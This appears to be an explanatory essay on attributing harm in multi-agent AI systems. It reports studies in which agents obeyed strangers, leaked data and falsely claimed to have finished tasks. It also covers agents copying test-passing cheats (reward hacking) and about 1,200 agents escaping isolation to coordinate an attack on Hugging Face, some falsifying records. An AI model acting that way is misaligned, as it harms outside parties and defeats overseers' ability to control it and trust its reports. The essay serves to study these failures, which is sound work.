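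Researchers tested 13 models on 62 failures in a simulated online shop. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, but the scores were too close to rank the models reliably. There were five failures that no model could repair. A repair can also succeed at a step other than the one where the trouble started. And a firm could replay the loss of the archive only if it had saved a copy of the storage system, and with that copy it would probably still have the archive.

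A more basic problem with using any of these methods on A is that they start from a failed task, whereas A succeeded at its task of cutting storage costs. The firm would have no failed run to investigate until the archive's owner complained.

### When agents learn from each other

Harm can spread between peer agents as well as from a parent to the agents it instructs. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, lasting memory and control of a computer. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

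The paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information and passed unsafe practices to one another. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the computer's state showed they hadn't.

The false reports matter for record-keeping, because A learns what its workers did mainly from their summaries. An investigator would need the storage system's own log as well. The agents could also rewrite their own instruction files, so the instructions found after a harm may differ from those an agent had at the time. The study shows that these things can happen but not how often, since the researchers were looking for failures.

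*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured the sideways spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. Passing the faulty test by breaking this rule counted as cheating.

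Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' earlier programs, marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the team's file cheated too. Warnings worked better if they came early. When one teammate had cheated and nobody warned the others, 61 of 80 agents followed. With one warning, 12 did, and with two warnings, 2 did. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

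Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

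All of this concerns one kind of programming task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In one experiment without a planted cheat, 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had neither the sentence nor any earlier work to read.

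The harm began with 133 agents, not one, because somebody had written the same sentence into every agent's instructions. A's three workers could similarly go wrong together, because A gave them all the same message.

### 1,200 agents and several beginnings

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face that California is now suing over. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

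The agent that set up the main message board is one candidate for the origin. About ten hours later, it handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent became an organizer and gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received work from this organizer, directly or through others.

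But the agent that founded the main message board didn't lead the attack. METR believes that this agent prompted the search for Hugging Face passwords and access keys. Another agent found some and later discovered a way in, a third gained deeper access, and several more coordinated the rest. Agents had also started a different message board five hours before the main one, so they might well have found each other without the founder.

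OpenAI had launched these agents side by side, and none of them had created another. A record of launches would trace each agent directly to OpenAI and omit how the agents recruited each other and handed over work. The organizer took over the founder's work much as a successor would, although the founder hadn't created it. Similarly, an impact measure that covered only the agents A creates would miss any agents that A recruits.

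Part of the cause lay outside the agents, as in Vaid's experiment. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. According to METR, agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat and found each other that way.

METR had unusually good records. From a random sample of 100 messages, it estimated that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Even so, most transcripts had small gaps, and about 7% contained entries that agents had falsified, though as far as METR could see, they did so only in small tests. The transcripts were so long that METR left much of the reading to AI agents, and it sometimes took a while to notice their mistakes.

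### From a chain to a network

If agents influence each other, an investigator needs to map that influence as a network instead of a chain. Nian and colleagues draw an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first agent's output influenced what the second one did. Attribution completeness then depends on recovering the part of the network that led to each action.

Suppose worker 1 writes in a shared file that any archive nobody at the firm has opened for a year is safe to delete. Worker 2 reads this and deletes one. The delegation chain runs from worker 2 to A to the firm and leaves out worker 1. To find worker 1, an investigator would need a record of what worker 2 had read as well as who launched worker 2.

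A network of influence among agents can have many more links than a chain of launches. If A has 39 descendants, there are 39 launches to record. But each of the 40 agents could influence any of the other 39, which gives 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible links.

A log can show that worker 2 read the note, but not that the note changed what worker 2 did. In Vaid's experiments, some agents saw an accepted cheat on one problem and then got a new problem with no earlier work to look at. Of these agents, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen the cheat. If seeing a cheat never stopped an agent from cheating, the earlier cheat explains 38 of every 70 cases of cheating, or 54%. The other 46% would have happened anyway, and no log could show which cases belong to which group.

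The effect of one influence can also be hard to detect when there are several. In another of the experiments, 44% of agents cheated when they saw no accepted cheats, 96% when they saw one and 100% when they saw three. For an agent that saw three, removing any one would have made almost no difference. If each was enough by itself to make the agent cheat, Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each of the three teammates a degree of responsibility of only 1/3.

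None of this excuses A, which chose to launch several workers, gave them a shared file and decided who could write in it. Those acts are easy to find in a log, even if nobody can tell which worker started a bad habit. Similarly, in Vaid's teams, whoever controlled the "accepted" label had more influence over the outcome than any one agent. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when one line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

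What a successor inherits also matters. When fresh agents took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated on the new problem, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat. A's small model might inherit more than notes, because A could train it on the workers' decisions. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that gets into training data has a lasting effect.

### Testing agents together

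If agents behave differently around other agents, testing them one at a time will miss some dangers. Neumann and Singh (2026) made a broader version of this argument in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* in March, before Vaid's results. They use "cascade" to describe how the parts of an AI system affect one another and together build up effects that no part would have alone.

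Their example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. One part of the system looks up the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A second part, from another supplier, classes the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to one. The company then files a formal report over a passing remark, even though each part of the system may have done what its maker intended.

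Neumann and Singh distinguish two kinds of cascade. In a component cascade, the effects of connected parts build up, as they do in the chatbot. In a stakeholder cascade, different companies control different parts, and each usually sees only its own. The company that trained A's base model can't see A's task messages, and the firm can't see how the model was trained. METR could study the July attack largely because one company had run all the agents and chose to share the records.

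The paper makes an argument but doesn't measure how often cascades cause harm. Vaid's results are strong evidence for the paper's main point, because the same model rarely cheated alone but usually cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. An evaluator who tested only single agents would have judged the model fairly honest.

The number of combinations makes such tests difficult in practice. A system with five parts, each with three possible settings, has 3⁵ = 243 versions, and the parts may change from week to week. Neumann and Singh want these tests to supplement tests of single models. For A, a reasonable start would be to run all three workers together on a copy of the storage system, with the shared file they would actually use.

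### What full records cost

One objection to keeping all these records is that they are expensive and intrusive. To show what each worker read, the firm might have to keep copies of customers' files, including the ones A was supposed to delete.

Nian and colleagues reply that these are reasons to design records better. A firm can record only the actions its rules cover, black out personal details, encrypt the rest, or keep a short mathematical fingerprint of a file in place of the file. The archive's owner could then prove which file the worker deleted by producing another copy whose fingerprint matches. Their tool slowed each tool call by a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

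That answers the worry about delay better than the worry about money. Checking and recording a call takes 8.3 milliseconds, but someone also has to store the records and read them after harm occurs. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to analyze a few days of activity. Spending that much to investigate the loss of an archive worth $1 million would rarely make sense.

The privacy problem is also only partly solved. Nian and colleagues admit that they haven't shown how to keep records detailed enough for an investigation while obeying laws that limit how much personal data a firm may hold. Recording less means guessing in advance which details will matter. A firm that saw no reason to log outsiders' visits to its archive would have saved some money and protected some privacy, but it would have no record that anyone else had used it.
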